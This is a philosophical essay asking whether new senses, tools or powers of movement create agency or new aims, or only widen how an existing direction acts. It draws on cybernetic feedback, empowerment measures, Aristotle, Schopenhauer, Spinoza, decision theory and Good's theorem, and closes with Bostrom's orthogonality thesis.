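# Do new senses, tools or powers of movement create agency, or only new ways for an existing direction to act?

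## What the question asks

Agency is the capacity to steer outcomes toward an aim by one's own action. People and animals have it, some machines may have it, and any of them can gain new means of sensing, acting or remembering. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what these new means do. They might create an agent where there was none, give an existing agent a new aim, or help it pursue an aim it already had.

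A new tool might widen an agent's reach, give it a new aim or create a new agent, and a boat can illustrate all three. Suppose a woman cannot visit a friend across a river until a neighbour gives her a small sailing boat. The boat widens her reach, because she can now do what she already wanted to do. After a summer of crossings she has come to love sailing and goes out even when her friend is away, so she has a new aim. Then she fits the boat with a device that reads a compass and moves the rudder, and she sends it across with a parcel and nobody aboard. It holds its course through the gusts. There may now be a new agent, though that depends a good deal on what counts as an agent.

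### Agency, direction and capability

A person acts when she raises an arm to reach for a book, but if somebody lifts her wrist or a muscle goes into spasm, the movement just happens to her. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this contrast to distinguish action from other movement, and the contrast explains the words "by one's own action" in the definition above. In the broadest sense of agency recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that causes a change is an agent, including a river that carries a boat downstream, so agency is nearly everywhere. In the narrow sense, which goes back to Aristotle and which the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, only a being that can act intentionally has agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that it is hard to give a positive account of simpler cases with a theory that starts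 from human intention.

A sense of agency between these two suits the question, which covers bacteria and steering gear as well as people. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Following earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues, it adds that the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have some goal or norm, and adapt what it does to that goal.

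A system's *direction* is what its behaviour tends toward across changes in circumstances, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Steering toward a place takes more than arriving there, since a log can drift to the far bank without steering. A direction that belongs to an agent is an *aim*, or goal.

We can find a direction by changing the circumstances and watching how behavior changes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a series on the causal foundations of AI safety, give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If he gets a type of grass that needs less water, he may well water less. The same test distinguishes the woman from her steering device. Both correct for a gust that swings the bow, so the boat follows much the same line whichever of them is steering. But if the friend moves to a house upstream, the woman changes course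 and the device does not. The device has a direction, a compass heading, but that heading leads to the friend only because the woman chose it.

A *capability* is anything that widens what a system can detect, do or retain. Sensors are the parts through which the world affects a system, and effectors are the parts through which the system affects the world. On the boat, the compass is a sensor and the rudder is an effector. It is not always obvious whose parts they are. Abel and colleagues repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which belongs with either the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity.

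*Persistence* means continuing over time while carrying forward memory or internal state. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists it as a defining property of agentic systems, which accumulate "state, context, and experience" as they run. MacDermott and colleagues say persistence matters because an agent without it cannot coherently pursue a goal.

### The loop of sensing and acting

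Suppose the device has to hold a heading of 90 degrees, due east. A gust pushes the bow to 97. The device compares the compass reading with 90 and turns the rudder, which swings the bow back to 93. It then turns the rudder again, by less. Each action changes what the system senses next, which in turn affects its next action.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, built an account of purpose on this loop. They called it negative feedback, meaning that the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does. Their contrast was between a gun and a target-seeking torpedo. People use guns for purposes, but reaching a target is no part of how a gun works, and one can fire it at random. The torpedo takes signals from the target and corrects its run. The bare boat is like the gun in this respect and the self-steering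 boat is like the torpedo. (There is an oddity in their scheme, which reserves purpose for objects that are the source of their own output energy and classes a soaring bird as passive. A boat under sail would presumably be passive too, unless its steering gear had a motor.)

The feedback loop can fail while the aim stays the same. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in controlling movement. When such a patient tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the hand makes larger and larger swings as the glass comes near and spills the water, though the patient still means to drink. Sensors also limit how an animal can pursue something. A bloodhound follows a trail because it can smell only how near the source is, whereas a cat that sees a running mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be. Better eyes would give the bloodhound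 a better way to hunt, but nothing in the example suggests that they would change what it hunts for.

The rule that connects sensing to acting is a *policy*. For every situation the system can detect, a policy gives an action, or a probability for each action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes one out for a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit:

$$\pi(\text{on} \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s < 70 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

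Here *s* is the current temperature and π the probability of turning the heater on. This policy depends only on the present moment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general form, in which an agent is a function from its whole history of actions and observations to probabilities for its next action. Only a system that persists can follow such a policy, because something has to retain the history.

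A new capability leaves the old policy incomplete. If the thermostat gains a fan, the rule above doesn't assign a probability to running it. If it gains a humidity sensor, it can detect differences that the rule doesn't take into account. Somebody or something has to extend the rule. If the extension follows the old direction, so that the fan runs whenever that brings the room closer to 70 degrees, the fan has only added to what the thermostat can do. If the extended rule tends toward some other result, the direction has changed. A system can't use a new capability without changing its policy, so a policy change by itself is weak evidence that the direction has changed.

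Reach can be measured. Abel, Bowling and colleagues take over the notion of *empowerment*, an agent's ability to influence what it will observe later; a car with a full tank has more of it than a car with an empty one. In its original form, empowerment over *n* steps is

$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A_{1:n}; O_n)$$

which is the mutual information between a sequence of *n* actions and the observation that follows it, for whichever way of choosing the actions makes that figure largest. Mutual information states, in bits, how much one learns about the observation from knowing the actions. Where every action has a certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes that the agent can bring about. If the woman can walk to four places on her own bank, her empowerment is 2 bits. A boat that opens up four more places on the other side brings it to 3. No aim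 appears in the formula, and she would gain the same extra bit if she had no friend over there and no wish to cross.

### When a capability might make an agent

Abel, Bowling and colleagues pair empowerment with *plasticity*, the extent to which an agent's observations shape its actions, and suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of each. If so, gaining a first sensor or effector could be enough to make a system an agent. The proposal is very broad, because the same paper proves that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so the river is an agent whenever the woman sailing on it is. Two-way influence seems insufficient to count as steering toward anything.

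Other definitions are stricter, and the self-steering boat meets some more nearly than others. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agents, defines an agent as something that works on a task by perceiving, keeping track of state, deciding, acting and adapting to feedback. The boat comes close to meeting this definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements, including standing intent and an appraisal of what is significant, and a system that lacks any of them is not an agent "however capable the system may be". *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the results of alternative actions as the essential property of agency. A device that only responds to compass error has no such model, so it is not an agent under this definition.

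Watching the boat more closely will not decide among these. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, because it already assumes that behaviour is the mark of agency, and that behaviour can mislead about what goes on inside.

The choice of definition can also decide whether a case counts as a new agent or as wider reach. MacDermott and colleagues use "agent" only for systems that act, so they don't count a completely paralysed person as one. If that person received an implant that let them move a cursor, the implant would, by this definition, create an agent. Most people would say instead that the person already wanted many things and now has a way to pursue them. The two descriptions don't differ on any fact about the implant or the person.

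### Final and instrumental aims

The summer on the river gave the woman several new aims. She wanted to keep the hull dry, learn the currents and find a mooring near her friend's house. These are *instrumental aims*, which she pursues only because they serve another aim. Sailing, which she loves, is a *final aim*, pursued for its own sake.

The distinction is old. Aristotle writes in *Nicomachean Ethics* that we choose wealth, flutes and instruments in general for the sake of something else, but would choose honour, pleasure and reason even "if nothing resulted from them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) arrives at a similar distinction by repeated questioning. If we ask why it is good to help people in need, then why that answer names something good, and keep going, at some point we can only reply that it just is good.

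Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against confusing the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from elsewhere. Only the first distinction matters for the boat example. Whether the woman now pursues sailing as an end is a separate question from whether sailing has value in itself.

Suppose the town builds a bridge, so the woman can walk across to see her friend. If the boat was only ever a means, she stops maintaining it and keeping track of the currents. If she has come to love sailing, she keeps going out. Before the bridge, an observer might have seen no difference between the two cases. New instrumental aims are compatible with an unchanged direction, and we should expect them when new means become available. A new final aim is a change of direction, because in some circumstances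 her behaviour now tends toward something it did not tend toward before. A list of the new things that a creature or machine does after gaining a capability cannot show which has happened. To find out, one has to find or arrange a situation in which it no longer needs the capability for its old aim, and see whether it keeps doing the new things anyway.

An aim can be both final and instrumental. Aristotle says that we choose honour both for itself and for the sake of happiness, and the woman may sail for pleasure on the way to her friend. Whether an aim is new also depends on how broad the original aim was. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill discusses the love of money, which starts as a desire for what money buys and often becomes a desire for money itself, sometimes stronger than any wish to spend it. Although this seems to be a new final aim, Mill denies that it is different from the desire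 for happiness, because money has become part of the person's happiness. By the same reasoning, sailing is a new aim if the woman originally wanted to see her friend, but part of an old one if she wanted to live happily. The dispute has substance only if somebody states the old aim before the capability arrives, and states it narrowly enough that a later aim could fall outside it.

### Origin and change

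Where a direction comes from is a separate question from whether a new capability changes a direction that already exists. The psychologist Gordon Allport kept these questions apart. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) describes a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. He may now be a wealthy banker with no need of a sailor's wage, but he still craves the sea. Allport accepts that every adult motive grew out of earlier ones, possibly out of instinct or the bodily tensions of infancy, but he holds that the remaining tie is "historical, not functional". The old need explains how the craving began but no longer sustains it.

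One could also hold that all direction exists before any organ or tool, and that organs and tools then change it. Or one could think that direction first arises from having a body that moves, and that further equipment doesn't change it after that. Evidence about where direction comes from therefore has to be separated from evidence about whether equipment changes it. If an animal showed preferences before it could act on them, that would be evidence about where its direction came from, but the animal might still acquire further final aims once it could move.

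Two of the main views concern aims and two concern what makes something an agent, so a person can consistently hold one of each. One view of aims is that direction comes before the organs and tools that serve it, which only give it more ways to act. The rival view is that new capabilities bring new aims, because what a creature can do shapes what it comes to want. One account of agency is based on a system's organisation, and in particular on whether the system has *norms*, standards by which its activity can go well or badly for the system itself. The other counts something as an agent when treating it as one helps an observer predict what it will do.

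## The view that direction comes before the organs and tools that serve it

The woman already had a friend to visit when the neighbour gave her a boat. Some philosophers think that hands, horns and eyes are like her boat, serving what the animal was already disposed to do. They disagree about whether that disposition comes from intelligence, a will, or a striving to go on existing.

### Aristotle's reply to Anaxagoras

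Anaxagoras, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, held that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have hands. Aristotle reports this opinion in *On the Parts of Animals* without giving the reasons for it. He may supply one in *On the Soul*, where he says that Anaxagoras attributed mind to all animals, great and small. If all animals have mind, something else must explain why humans are so much cleverer, and the hand is an obvious candidate.

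Aristotle thought that humans have hands because they are the most intelligent animals, and that Anaxagoras had the order backwards. He argues that hands are instruments, and that nature, like a prudent person, always gives an instrument to an animal that can use it. It is better to give a flute to someone who already plays than to teach a flute owner to play, because the art is worth more than the flute and the lesser thing should be added to the greater. He also holds that nature brings about the best of what is possible. The most intelligent animal could use the most instruments, so it received the hand, which Aristotle calls "an instrument for further instruments". A hand can put down a spear and pick up a sword, while an animal with hooves cannot exchange them for anything else.

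One difficulty is that nobody learns the flute without a flute. Aristotle himself says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become lyre-players by playing the lyre. He could reply that an ability to learn may come before the hand, since he describes man as the animal most capable of *acquiring* handicrafts. A better comparison would then be giving a flute to a musical child. But the child becomes a musician only after getting the flute, and Anaxagoras could say that humans likewise became intelligent only after getting hands. Humans might have needed an unusual capacity to learn before hands were much use to them, and might then have become far more intelligent by using them.

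The flute comparison also shows only which plan is better. To conclude that humans got their hands this way, Aristotle needs the premise that nature does what is best. His translator William Ogle, in the introduction to the 1882 edition of *Parts of animals*, imagines how an ancient materialist would explain hands without that premise. In this account, an animal happened, among millions of possibilities, to develop a hand, used it and so became intelligent. The defender of purpose asks why, if everything is due to chance, organs everywhere suit their owners and we don't see a mass of ill-suited combinations. The materialist asks in reply whether ill-suited combinations don't also exist, and Ogle remarks that this partly anticipates Darwin.

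Aristotle applied his rule about organs more strictly to some parts than to others. He says that large animals contain a greater proportion of earthy matter and that nature uses the surplus to make horns, so the material for horns comes before their use. He also thought that stags rely on speed because their antlers do them more harm than good. And he thought that the body affects intelligence. Just before the passage on hands, he attributes children's lesser intelligence to their proportions, saying that the matter of a heavy upper body impedes the soul's movements.

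Aristotle puts intelligence before hands in the sense that intelligence explains why humans have them. He believed that the kinds of animals had always existed, so in his view there was never a time when humans were intelligent but had no hands.

Aristotle's argument is also only indirectly about aims. Intelligence widens what an animal can do, so it is a capability too, and his dispute with Anaxagoras is about which of two capabilities explains the other. He comes closer to direction when he discusses wading birds, whose long legs suit life in marshes. He says there that nature makes organs to suit the work, rather than the reverse.

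### Schopenhauer on horns and hunting rifles

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer quoted that remark with approval in *On the Will in Nature* (1836), which Mme. Karl Hillebrand translated in *Two Essays* (1907). But he disagreed with Aristotle about intelligence. He classed intelligence with claws and teeth, as equipment an animal has because its way of life requires it, and he held that will comes before all such equipment.

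Schopenhauer reached this view by thinking about ordinary action. When a woman raises her arm, she knows the event in two ways, as something she wills and as a movement she can see. He held that these are one event, so the willing does not cause the movement. He then extended the idea to the whole body, and eventually to everything. Immanuel Kant had used the phrase "thing in itself" for whatever lies behind the world as it appears to us, and Schopenhauer identified this with will, by which he meant a mostly unconscious striving. At the opening of *Comparative Anatomy*, his chapter on organs, he describes the body as "nothing other than will appearing in representation" (trans. Cartwright, Erdmann and Janaway, 2022), where representation means the world as someone perceives it. On this view, a bull's horns are the visible form of its will to butt.

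Schopenhauer compares the animal to a hunter, who chooses his gun, shot, knife and clothes to suit his game. If the hunter is going after wild boar, he takes a rifle and leaves the lighter gun for birds at home. In the same way, he says, the ox has horns because it intends to butt, rather than butting because it happens to have horns. Another of his examples is the anteater, which has powerful claws for tearing open termite nests, a long sticky tongue for drawing the termites out, and no teeth, because it doesn't need any. A naturalist who found its remains but had never heard of termites couldn't make sense of them.

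Schopenhauer means the will of the species, not of the individual animal, and he thinks each kind of animal expresses one fixed longing. The sloth, for instance, expresses a longing to live in trees, hanging from the branches and eating the leaves. Here he disagrees with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the French naturalist who had argued in *Philosophie zoologique* (1809) that animals' own efforts and habits gradually produce their organs. Lamarck thought that water birds spread their toes to swim, and that over many generations the skin between the toes grew into webs. Schopenhauer thought Lamarck was right to begin with the animal's will but wrong to place it earlier in time than the organ. He argued that a species that needed an organ to survive would have died out long before its efforts produced one. In his view the will is outside time, so there was never a generation of oxen that wanted horns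 and lacked them.

This avoids the objection to Lamarck, but it weakens the comparison with the hunter. The hunter makes his plan before he picks up the rifle, and he chooses the rifle because he knows what boar are like. Schopenhauer's will has no earlier time in which to choose, and it works without knowledge. If the will never existed apart from the horns, no discovery about the ancestry of cattle could show that it came first. The evidence for it would have to come from how well animals' organs fit their lives.

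Schopenhauer thought the fit was complete and no organ was idle. The stag's antlers were already a problem for that claim, if Aristotle was right about them. Charles Darwin added another in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), the teeth that form in the upper jaws of unborn calves but never cut through the gums. It is hard to say what longing such teeth express, but they make sense if cattle descend from animals that used upper front teeth. Descent also explains why giraffes and moles both have seven neck bones. Schopenhauer knew about this constancy and explained it partly by saying that some animal forms had come from others.

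### The butting calf

In one of Schopenhauer's observations, the behaviour does come before the organ in time. Young goats, rams and calves butt with their bare heads before they have horns. A young boar tries to slash sideways with tusks it hasn't grown yet, and neglects the small teeth it already has and could bite with. Schopenhauer took this to confirm that the endeavour to fight in a certain way produces the weapon.

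In the second century AD, the physician Galen wrote *On the Usefulness of the Parts*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an attempt to show that every feature of the body has a purposive, even divine, construction. Galen agreed with Aristotle that humans have hands because they are intelligent, and added that a lyre doesn't teach the musician to play. He had often seen calves butt before their horns grew and foals kick while their hooves were still soft. He suggested hatching the eggs of an eagle, a duck and a snake together. The two birds will try their wings before they can fly, and the snake will try to crawl while it is still too weak. He concluded that animals have a sense of what their parts are for that they cannot have learned from the parts themselves.

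The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell records Galen's scorn for the physician Asclepiades and others who denied that the eye was made for seeing. Galen complained that it was easy for such people to say that nature had worked to no purpose whenever they came to a difficulty.

Galen also experimented on a newborn goat. *The generous text*, a chapter on the Roman writer Pliny's medical books, discusses the experiment as an attempt to prove that animals have an untaught nature. Galen took the kid from its mother before it could learn anything from her and set out bowls of different foods, including wine, oil, honey and milk. The kid sniffed at them and drank the milk. This is good evidence of a preference that comes before experience, but not of one that comes before organs, because the kid already had a nose, a mouth and a stomach. The calf is a better case for that, since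 it lacks the organ.

Calves butt before their horns grow, so an individual's disposition to use an organ can appear before the organ does. This refutes the view that each calf learns to butt by discovering its horns and trying them out. But Schopenhauer wanted to explain why cattle have horns at all, and the calf's behaviour can't settle that. The disposition to butt could still exist because cattle have horns, just as a recruit can practise rifle drill with a broomstick before he has a rifle, although the drill exists because there are rifles.

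Darwin's theory of natural selection explains how calves could inherit both butting and horns without either having to evolve first. Suppose some distant ancestors of cattle had slightly thicker bone on the brow, and some were slightly readier to push with the head. Thicker bone made pushing safer, and more pushing made thick bone more useful. Animals with both traits won more fights and left more offspring, so over many generations the thick bone became horns and the pushing became butting. Their calves now inherit a readiness to butt, which appears early, and horns, which take longer to grow. Early butting may even be useful practice, at an age when the animals can't do each other much harm. The order in which traits appear in a calf's life need not match the order in which they evolved. Boys, for example, learn to talk years before they grow beards, but this doesn't show that speech evolved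 before facial hair.

Darwin thought it was difficult to tell whether habits or structures generally change first, and that "both probably often change almost simultaneously". He added that the order made no difference to his theory, but it does matter to Schopenhauer's, which requires the endeavour to explain the organ in every case.

Polled cattle, which are bred without horns, still butt one another. Their butting doesn't depend on having horns, which supports Schopenhauer. But if horns were simply how a will to butt appears to an observer, we would expect polled cattle to have them too.

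The Roman poet Lucretius reported the same behaviour before Galen, in *De Rerum Natura*. His calf butts angrily before its horns stick out, his panther and lion cubs fight with claws and teeth they barely have, and his fledglings trust their half-grown wings. He used these cases to argue that language arose naturally and was not invented by one person. Infants, he says, point at things before they can speak because each creature "feels by instinct to what use to put his powers". Yet Lucretius held the opposite view to Schopenhauer about organs. In an earlier passage, translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Eyes, Pre-existing Vision* (2024), he says there was no seeing before there were eyes. The two claims are consistent if organs came before their uses when animals first arose, and young animals have since been born with a feeling for the organs they will grow.

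Direction may still come first in a weaker sense. The ancestors of cattle presumably competed for mates and defended themselves before any of them had horns. If the direction is toward winning fights, it probably existed before horns, which gave the animals more ways to win. If it is toward butting in particular, it may have developed along with the horns.

### Spinoza on striving and power

In Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza says that each thing strives to persevere in its being as far as it can by its own power. This striving gives each existing thing a direction, however animals came by their organs. Spinoza rejected the idea that nature acts for the sake of ends, and counted the belief that eyes are for seeing among the prejudices that encourage this idea, so he could not have accepted Aristotle's view of nature as prudent.

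He argues that nothing in a thing's own nature can destroy it, because its nature is what makes it the thing it is. Destruction must come from outside. A thing therefore opposes whatever could destroy it, and this opposition is its striving to persevere. The last step is doubtful, because a stone that contains nothing that would destroy it may just stay as it is, without striving, until something breaks it. The first step also has apparent counterexamples, such as a candle that burns itself out.

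Spinoza's account treats organs and tools as differences in power. In Part II, he says that the more a body can do or undergo at once, the more its mind can perceive. In Part IV, he calls anything useful to us if it enables the body to be affected, or to affect other bodies, in more ways. This covers both sensors and effectors, and it resembles the pairing of plasticity with empowerment that Abel, Bowling and colleagues propose. But Spinoza's account also includes a direction that the added power serves, which neither of those measures contains.

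Whether more power leaves a thing's striving unchanged depends on the level of description. Spinoza identifies a thing's striving with its essence, so a thing cannot exchange its striving for another and remain the same thing. In the preface to Part IV, he says that a person who gains power does not change from one essence to another, and that a horse is destroyed as much by changing into a man as by changing into an insect. So a new capability can let an individual's striving act in more ways, or can change the individual so much that a different one takes its place, but it cannot give the same individual a new basic striving. Spinoza thought that a body might become a different individual without first becoming a corpse, and observed that a grown man would hardly believe he had once been an infant if he did not infer it from other people.

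Particular desires, however, vary with a person's condition, according to Spinoza, sometimes so much that they pull in opposite directions. He defines desire as a person's essence insofar as something that affects the person determines that essence toward some action. A body that can be affected by more things will therefore tend to have more kinds of desire. The woman who learned to sail could not have wanted the feel of a boat heeling in the wind before she had felt it. Spinoza can accept that this desire is new and still say that it expresses the striving she always had, much as Mill counted the love of money as part of happiness.

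But her behaviour could hardly show otherwise. If sailing makes her stronger, it serves her striving to persevere. If she goes out in a gale and drowns, Spinoza would say that external causes overpowered her, as he does of people who kill themselves. Whatever she does is consistent with this striving, so even building the bridge would not show whether the boat had changed it. Decision theorists avoid this problem by stating the agent's aim in advance as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The function stays the same when the agent gains new options.

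## Decision models in which the goal stays fixed while capabilities grow

A typical decision model has four parts: the possible outcomes, a utility for each outcome, the observations the agent can make and the actions it can take. A new sensor adds observations and a new tool adds actions. Neither changes the utilities, so a new capability can change what the agent does and how well it does it, but not what it is trying to get.

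### Two doors and a prize

Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a player may open only one. Without further information, her expected utility is 5 whichever door she picks.

A friend then gives her a free sensor that points to one of the doors and is right 80% of the time. She used to have two policies, open left and open right. She now has four, because she can also open the door the sensor points to, or the other one. The old policies are still worth 5 each, following the sensor is worth 8 and doing the opposite is worth 2, so she follows it.

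If she instead has a tool that opens both doors but lowers her utility by 1, she is certain to get the prize and her expected utility is 9. Adding the sensor gives her nine policies, since she can choose any of three actions for each of its two readings, but the best policy is still to open both doors whichever door the sensor indicates.

| Equipment | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
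| None | Open either door | 5 |
| Sensor | Open the door it points to | 8 |
| Tool | Open both doors | 9 |
| Sensor and tool | Open both doors, ignore the sensor | 9 |

The sensor is worth 3 to her before she has the tool and nothing afterwards. The same utilities explain why she would consult it every day for a year and then leave it in a drawer, though an observer might think her interests had changed. As with the bridge and the boat, we can check this by seeing whether she refuses to pay anything for a reading once she has the tool. If she still pays, she must care about something besides the prize that her list of utilities leaves out, perhaps the pleasure of using the sensor.

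The utilities stay fixed because of how the theory defines an act. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the version of the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. An act is any function from states of the world to outcomes, and the agent has preferences among all such functions, including ones that nobody can perform. Savage proved that if these preferences meet certain coherence conditions, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, distinguish this complete set of acts from the menu available on a given occasion. Before anybody built the tool, "get the prize for certain, less 1" was already in the complete set and the player already ranked it above guessing, so the tool only added it to her menu.

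The model assumes that the player's utilities stay fixed, so her case can't be evidence that equipment leaves aims unchanged. It does show how much new behaviour a fixed goal can explain.

### Good's theorem

The free sensor could not have lowered the player's expected utility, because she could still use her old policies. The statistician I. J. Good proved more generally, in a 1967 note, that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before choosing.

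Let the $H_i$ be hypotheses about the world, the $E_k$ the possible results of the observation, and $u_{ij}$ the utility of act $j$ if $H_i$ is true. Good's proof, as Torsell presents it, comes down to this inequality:

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

On the left, the agent picks the best act separately for each result, while on the right it picks one act and keeps to it whatever the result. When the player's sensor points left, opening the left door contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to her expected utility and opening the right door contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1. When it points right, the figures swap. Choosing separately gives her 4 + 4 = 8, and keeping to one door gives her 4 + 1 = 5. Ahmed and Salow draw an analogy with a government that may choose a different tax regime for each state of the country,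 which can do at least as well as one that must impose the same regime everywhere.

The two sides are equal when the same act is best after every result. Suppose the player knows that the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.9. If her sensor points right, the prize is still more than twice as likely to be on the left (0.18 against 0.08 before normalising). She opens the left door whatever the sensor shows, so it is worth nothing to her. In the original game, a sensor that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as one that is right 80% of the time, as long as she knows its error rate.

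The theorem is about expectations, so she may still lose a prize she would have won by guessing. Torsell describes forerunners of the theorem, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities based on more evidence when a probability based on less can be correct for the evidence it uses. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended Good's result to agents who learn from uncertain information.

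There are exceptions even when the observation uses up no money, time or opportunity. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense. If she first reads a plot summary that reveals the villain, she will choose the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the novel without the summary. Good's proof assumes that learning something doesn't affect the value of the acts, but reading the summary makes the novel less enjoyable.

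Other people may also respond to whether an agent looks. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor puts $1 in a black box if she expects the chooser to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she doesn't. The chooser thinks each prediction equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he looks, he becomes confident that the predictor expected it and takes the black box, which he values at only 50 cents before looking. This reasoning relies on causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. Looking can't change what is in the boxes, but it can lead him to take the one he now expects to be worth less.

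Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception, in which the observation itself is inexact. An unmarked clock's hand can point in 60 directions, and an observer can judge its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. Wherever the hand points, she becomes two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. If a bet on odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1, she should buy neither before looking, but after looking she buys the losing one. She can't correct for this because, on their account, she doesn't know exactly which three positions are consistent with what she saw. If she did, she could infer the middle one. They accept that philosophers dispute this account of perception, but that means Good's theorem depends on who is right.

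The proof also requires an agent whose beliefs and desires have exact numerical strengths. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) show that it doesn't apply to agents with imprecise beliefs and desires, given the plausible decision theories for such agents.

The agent does not acquire a new aim in any of these cases. The reader who knows who the villain is chooses differently, but she likes suspense as much as before. A new capability can make an agent worse off and lead it to act very differently without changing its utilities.

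### Measuring capability without a goal

Unlike the value of the player's sensor, empowerment does not depend on what the agent wants. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced this measure of reach, by which the boat gave its owner one extra bit. The paper treats an agent's actions and its later sensor readings as the two ends of a communication channel and measures how much information the channel can carry.

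A robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west and can sense which square it is on. In the open, its four moves have four distinct results, so its empowerment for one step is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave it where it is, so there are only three distinct results and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the sensor breaks, its empowerment is 0 everywhere, though it can move as freely as before. A working sensor can therefore raise empowerment without adding any actions.

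Klyubin and colleagues ran a simulation in which sensors evolved to suit a fixed set of movements. The agent moved one square at a time on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its sensor reported which of up to 20 sampling points had the strongest signal, but the agent had no task that used this information. The evolutionary search favoured sensors that gave the highest empowerment over four steps, with a tiny penalty for each sampling point. Ten squares from the source, the best sensor gave about 4.32 bits, the most that 20 distinguishable readings allow, and roughly tracked the agent's position. At 20 squares from the source along each axis, the best sensor gave only 2.81 bits and captured the direction of the source.

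Selection for empowerment can favour equipment that does not help the agent get anything it wants. Klyubin and colleagues point out that if eyes use up resources, this selection will remove them from an animal that lives in total darkness. But if the animal can produce a flash that it can see, selection will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing does the animal any good.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a robot assisting a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. The robot can let the person operate a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, while blocking the goals, or it can freeze the board and let the person reach whichever goal they have. The switches give 9 bits of empowerment, because the person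 has eight choices at each step, counting doing nothing, and every sequence of choices leaves a different trace. Letting the person reach their goal gives about 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

An agent can also have empowerment as its aim. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as a universal utility function, which they summed up as keeping one's options open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the idea by observing that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. They acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will seek a state somebody else wants it to reach only if that state happens to leave it with many options.

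For such an agent, a new sensor can change where it goes. A robot that senses only by touch has no reason to prefer a lit room to a dark one. If it gains a camera, it can distinguish more results of its movements in the light, so it heads for the lit room and stays there. In the mathematics of *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor selects "the components the agent seeks to control". Whether the robot has a new aim depends on how we state the old one. If its aim was to have as many distinguishable options as possible, the camera only changed how it pursues that aim, but if its aim was to control what it could touch, it now has a different aim. This ambiguity doesn't arise with the prize, because its utility doesn't depend on the player's equipment.

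### Intelligence and final goals

Greater intelligence is also a new capability, and a far more general one than a sensor. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

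Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a search for the best plan can serve any goal. David Hume held that beliefs can't motivate anybody without a desire. That would support Bostrom's thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be an excellent planner.

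Someone who thinks that wisdom includes knowing what is worth wanting could therefore accept the thesis and say that Bostrom's definition of intelligence is too narrow to contradict them. Bostrom also accepts that a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and that an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy they are to build.

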